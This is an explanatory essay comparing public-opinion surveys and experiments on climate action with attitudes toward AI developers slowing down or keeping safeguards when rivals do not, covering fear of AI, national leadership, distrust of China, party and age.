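When people's support depends on what others do, their beliefs about those others matter too. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. They found that 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and 89% wanted more political action. When the same people estimated how many others in their country would give 1%, the average answer was 43%, according to Our World in Data.

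Andre and colleagues also found that people were more willing to contribute when they believed others would. They warn that underestimating others' willingness could hold back climate action. This doesn't contradict the surveys about countries, because the question here was about personal money, as in the contribution games, and about fellow citizens rather than foreign governments. A person can want her country to act alone and still hesitate to give up 1% of her own income if she thinks her neighbours won't.

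Recent experiments suggest that correcting people's low expectations of others does very little to make them more willing to act. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,653 participants in 11 countries that told people how many of their fellow citizens believed in human-caused climate change. The information was largely ineffective, apart from a slight and uncertain increase in willingness to voice an opinion. It concerned beliefs rather than willingness to pay, so the experiment didn't directly test the gap between 69% and 43%.

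*Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports on a study of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. It says that people often underestimate how much others support climate action but overestimate how much others do. Correcting both beliefs could encourage and discourage people at once. People who expect more of others may be willing to give more as a result, or they may already be generous and assume that others are too.

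Governments' promises can also influence opinion abroad. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* tested pledges in three experiments across ten major emitters. Unconditional pledges made people in other countries more supportive of ambitious policies of their own, but pledges that depended on other countries acting did not.

That finding gives some support to Amodei's Race to the Top, the idea that a careful company influences others by example. It also suggests that an offer to slow down if rivals do may persuade fewer people than slowing down first. However, the experiments measured foreign public opinion, whereas a rival company answers to its investors and customers.

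### Emissions and an AI race

A tonne of carbon dioxide that one country avoids emitting reduces warming by about the same amount whatever other countries emit, so cutting emissions helps even if others keep polluting. Similarly, one developer's safety limits can reduce some AI harms, such as dangerous health advice, even if its rivals don't have them.

The more people see AI as an arms race, the less the climate results should apply to it. In a race with a large prize for the winner, the value of each side's choice depends on what the other side does. If the first developer to build a very powerful system gains a lasting advantage, a careful developer that finishes second may not have prevented any harm. Military competition is more like this than climate policy is, because an enemy's new weapon makes one's own more useful. In the weapons polls, support for AI weapons rose by 14 or 15 points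 when people considered others developing them first, whereas average American support for emissions cuts stayed about the same after news of rising emissions abroad.

Burning less coal also gives a country cleaner air, even if the rest of the world does nothing. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer acknowledge that asking about coal might therefore have raised support for unilateral action. They doubt it did, because the results were similar in China, where air pollution is severe, and the United States, where it is much lower. But their Chinese and American respondents were choosing between international agreements, so the similarity isn't strong evidence that clean air plays no part in support for acting alone. Safeguards on a released AI model bring a comparable benefit to the company's own users, but a pause in training does much less for them and may only delay a product they want.

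A carbon tax raises costs by a known amount, and a government can lower it if other countries don't follow, but an AI developer that falls behind may never catch up. The developer's customers can also switch to a rival within minutes, while a factory takes years to move abroad to escape a carbon tax. Either difference could make unilateral restraint look more futile for a company than for a country.

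Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer suggest that an international norm may be emerging that fighting climate change is right even when others fail to do it. Scientists and campaigners had been building that norm for decades before most of these surveys. There is no norm of similar age about what an AI developer should do when its rivals drop a safety practice, so opinions about it are probably easier to change.

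A lone AI developer has one advantage over a country that taxes carbon alone, which is that the public bears less of the cost. Citizens who support a national carbon tax expect to pay it, and about half of those in the 2019 experiment approved anyway. When an AI company delays a model, its owners and employees bear most of the cost. A citizen who would pay more for fuel even if China did not act therefore has less to lose by asking Anthropic to delay a model for six weeks, even if OpenAI does not.

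## What makes people more or less willing to bear the cost

Anthropic's six-week delay had almost no downside for most citizens, so whether they accept such a delay probably depends on other things, such as how dangerous they think AI is and how much they want their country to lead. Surveys can show which of these views tend to go together, but showing that one causes another takes an experiment, and researchers have run few of those on AI. Nearly all the evidence concerns a country that might fall behind China, rather than a company that might fall behind a rival.

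### Fear of AI

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to want it slowed down. In Politico's September poll, Trump and Harris voters differed only slightly more on pausing AI than in their fear of extinction. The link between fear and support for slowing AI is a correlation, and a general dislike of AI could produce both.

Experiments have not confirmed that fear makes people more willing to bear the cost. When Zhang and Dafoe warned Americans that countries might lose control of military AI, one version of the warning slightly lowered support for investing in military AI, but a nearly identical version did not. In the paid race game, players chose Safe no more often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%.

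The kind of danger people have in mind may matter more than how afraid they are. In the Los Angeles Times article on the Associated Press poll, Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, is deeply concerned about AI's effects on children, while Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. A company that keeps its safeguards can protect the children who use its products, whatever its rivals do, but it can't prevent the job loss Theusch fears. Both might call AI dangerous in a poll, but only Stewart has an obvious reason to want one developer to keep its safeguards when rivals don't.

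### The wish to lead

Americans are less united about leading the world in AI than politicians' speeches suggest, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important.

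The public seems much keener on American leadership in AI in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a survey of 2,000 members of its American Life Panel. In spring 2025, they rated the importance of that leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). 37% chose 10, and 72% chose at least 6. RAND concluded that the public clearly shared the Trump administration's view of AI as a contest the country must win.

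The two sets of answers are closer than the two descriptions of them:

| Importance of US leadership | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | RAND, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest answers | 43% (extremely or very important) | 44% (9 or 10) |
| All favourable answers | 77% (at least somewhat important) | 72% (6 or more) |
| Low answers | 22% (not too or not at all important) | 15% (4 or less) |

Pew Research Center led with the people who felt strongly, while RAND emphasised everyone above the middle of the scale. The answer formats also differed, so a person who found leadership mildly desirable could pick "somewhat important" in Pew's survey but had to choose a number in RAND's, where 13% chose exactly 5. The surveys were more than a year apart, and RAND asked about using AI as well as developing it, so the close match may be partly luck.

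Neither survey measured what people would give up to lead. The Associated Press and NORC didn't measure this either when they polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten gave high priority to human control of AI and slightly under half to competing with China, but respondents rated each goal separately. At least a quarter of them must have rated both highly, and the poll can't show which goal they would choose if the two conflicted.

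In an April 2026 survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), voters did have to choose, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. This is better evidence about Americans than Politico's figures for Canada and Britain, because these respondents considered losing the lead to their own country's main rival. But the word "potentially" makes the loss easier to accept, and stricter rules would bind every American developer.

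RAND also examined whether Americans want to lead in AI because of China or because of the technology itself. People who knew more about AI applications valued American leadership more, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. They were no more worried than others about China becoming the leader. RAND infers that many Americans want to lead for the opportunities the technology offers, and that concern about China comes from a broader sense of rivalry.

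That inference rests on correlations, which have other possible explanations. People who like technology may both learn about AI and want their country to excel at it. The answers about China were also almost identical to those about American leadership, with 38% choosing 10 and 72% choosing at least 6, so some respondents may have treated the two questions as one. If RAND is right, the distinction matters for restraint, because people who want to stay ahead of China will ask whether China is also waiting, whereas those who want AI's benefits can wait six weeks for them.

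### Who seems to be ahead

In Pew Research Center's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, three times the 12% who thought the United States was. Another 18% considered the countries about equal, and 33% weren't sure. People who think their country is behind might want it to hurry. Among the groups in the survey, the pattern runs the other way:

| Group | China is more advanced | US is more advanced | US leadership is extremely or very important |
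|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 7% | 36% |
| Men | 31% | 18% | 50% |
| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 9% | 34% |
| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 17% | 54% |

The groups most likely to think China is ahead care least about the US leading. This pattern may not hold for individuals, and it doesn't show that one belief causes the other. Patriotic people, for example, may both value American leadership and assume that their country has it.

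Experiments have given mixed results. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were no keener to invest in military AI after reading a claim that China was on course to win. America's New Majority Project, an advocacy pollster, did find a shift in a survey published by mid-2024. The share of Americans who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points, to 33%, after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. But the same people answered both times, with an argument for speed in between, so they may have guessed which answer the pollsters expected.

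Beliefs about who leads also vary a lot with the question asked. *People around the world see a winner on AI* describes a Public First poll in which just over half of Americans saw the United States as the dominant AI superpower. In Pew Research Center's survey, only a quarter of those who picked one of the two countries picked their own. People may take "dominant" to mean having money and large companies, and "more advanced" to mean having better technology. Beliefs this unsettled probably aren't a firm basis for people's views on restraint.

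### Paying to stay ahead

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security* (2024), the political scientist Scott Singer reports two experiments, one from Taiwan and one from Britain, that come closer to measuring what people would give up when a rival country threatens them.

Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced computer chips, and many people there believe that other countries' dependence on the chips helps protect the island. In May and June 2024, Singer surveyed 2,501 people in Taiwan, all of whom were told this. One random group read nothing more. Others also read that the United States was spending billions on its own chip industry and could overtake Taiwan within five or ten years, or read the same about China. He then asked whether they would support restricting chip exports if doing so raised the cost of living by 10%.

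Support was about 50% among people who read nothing about a competitor and 59% among those who read about China. Reading about the United States made no significant difference. Singer assigned the texts at random, so the increase can be attributed to reading about the Chinese challenge.

In the British experiment, 1,793 people said whether the government should buy surveillance cameras for public spaces from a British firm or an equally good foreign one. The foreign firm was either American or Chinese, and it either charged the same as the British firm or offered a 50% discount. The discount made people 21 percentage points less likely to choose the British cameras when the foreign firm was American, but only 7 points less likely when it was Chinese, and the smaller effect was of borderline statistical significance. So people were more willing to pay extra when the cheaper supplier was an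 adversary.

These percentages exclude people who didn't choose a firm. More than a quarter of each group wanted the government not to buy the cameras at all.

Taiwanese participants accepted higher prices to keep a technological lead, and British participants accepted them to avoid a security risk, so neither group was paying for restraint. If the results carry over to AI, a threat from China would make people more willing to pay for their country to compete harder, and perhaps less willing to let it slow down. All the costs were also hypothetical, and few people can picture how a 10% rise in prices would affect them.

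Climate researchers have varied how much a climate policy would cost households and found that support falls a lot when the cost is very high. There seems to be no similar experiment on AI, where it is harder to identify what an ordinary person would lose from restraint. For Theusch, the truck driver, faster AI is the threat to his income, so a delay could save him money. In a February 2026 Change Research survey of 1,741 registered voters, 70% expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of those, 43% expected a change for the worse and 25% a change for the better. More voters therefore have a personal reason to welcome a slowdown than to resent one, although a general slowdown would help them more than a delay by one company.

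### Distrust of China

In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI.

This distrust could leave unconditional support for a slowdown unchanged but turn most conditional supporters into opponents in practice, because they would expect China to cheat. The pollsters measured the distrust but not its effect on support for restraint, so this is a prediction.

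Singer's experiments show that it matters which country the rival is, but trust may not be the only reason, because China also differs from the United States in its military threat and form of government. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, distrust of China was not clearly associated with support for military AI in any country. Distrust of a government also doesn't stop people from using its country's products. RAND notes that the chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became the most downloaded app in both major app stores after its release in January 2025.

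### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about the speed of AI development than about controlling it. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of both parties gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but the parties differed on competing with other countries and limiting environmental harm.

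Republicans therefore seem about as interested as Democrats in keeping AI under control, but more reluctant to lose a race to do so. If so, party should matter less when one American developer holds back and its American rivals do not, because the country as a whole gives up little. But this may not hold, since the parties split sharply over the Pentagon dispute once a question set Anthropic against a member of Trump's cabinet.

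All these party differences are associations. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a party, but they could tell randomly chosen groups that Trump opposes a slowdown, or that a Republican senator supports one, and see whether Republicans' answers change.

Party also mattered in Taiwan. Singer estimates that, when no competitor was mentioned, about 69% of governing-party voters in their forties would accept the higher cost of living, compared with 41% of main-opposition voters in the same age group. He also argues that the Chinese challenge affected only the governing party's voters, because the effect was statistically significant only among them. That doesn't establish that the effect differed between the groups.

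Older people care more about leading. In Pew Research Center's survey, the share who thought American leadership extremely or very important rose steadily with age:

| Age | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| 30–49 | 37% | 25% |
| 50–64 | 51% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 56% | 11% |

RAND found the same tendency. In Taiwan, 66% of people aged 70 or over would accept the higher cost of living, compared with 47% of those in their twenties. A single survey can't show whether today's young people will care more about leading as they age.

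The relationship between age and concern about AI's speed is less consistent. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of adults under 30 held that view in the September poll, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. In an earlier Fox News poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast. However, Fox News asked about the use of AI, while the Associated Press asked about its development. An older person could dislike dealing with AI at the bank and still want American developers to keep going.

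Young voters may be easier for a careful developer to win over. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, younger voters leaned towards the industry monitoring itself, while men and voters aged 65 and over preferred Congress. Young people who want a slower pace and care little about national leadership in AI have fewer reasons to object when a company slows down alone. These are only tendencies, and views vary within each group.

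### Using AI

In Just Capital's survey, daily AI users were slightly more likely than other adults to support a slowdown for more careful evaluation. RAND found that people more familiar with AI were also more likely to value American leadership, which might suggest that frequent users would be impatient with caution. The two results are compatible, since a person who relies on AI can want her country to lead and also want the next model to work properly.

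In Pew Research Center's survey, 36% of both chatbot users and non-users thought China was more advanced. Among users, 16% put the United States ahead, compared with 9% of non-users, mainly because fewer users were unsure.

People choose whether to use AI, so none of this shows how using it affects their opinions. A researcher could give randomly chosen non-users a free subscription for several months, then ask them and the remaining non-users about a developer that delays its next model.

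### Students in Beijing

Americans whose support is conditional would want to know whether people in China favour restraint too. Corvino and Li (2024), writing in *Survey*, polled 1,028 students online at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities, from 18 to 20 April 2024. Of these students, 35% favoured pausing the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months and 43% opposed it.

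A worldwide pause would have stopped American developers too. Nearly all students who wanted China to pause even if no other country did should also have supported a worldwide pause, so their share is very unlikely to have exceeded 35%.

The students were also optimistic: 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, and only 17% saw a possible threat to the human race. Americans in 2023 were more worried and more in favour of a pause, which fits the association between fear and caution. But elite students in Beijing differ from American adults in many other ways, so fear may explain little of the difference in support for a pause.

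Support for a pause was low among the students, but 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% rejected the idea that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Results were similar in an earlier Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, which Corvino and Li cite. About a third of its respondents supported some form of six-month pause, while 91% wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for large models used in social services.

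Corvino and Li warn that students at two elite universities can't represent the Chinese public. The students also had to submit their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have discouraged them from criticising the government. That is a particular problem for the questions on regulation and cooperation, where the popular answers matched official policy.

More recent evidence comes from a broader group of Chinese people but doesn't cover a pause. In Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 experiment, giving a rule a safety purpose hardly raised Chinese support for it. Americans who would accept a slowdown only if China joined therefore have little reason to expect Chinese citizens to press their government for one, although those citizens might well accept safety rules that let development continue.
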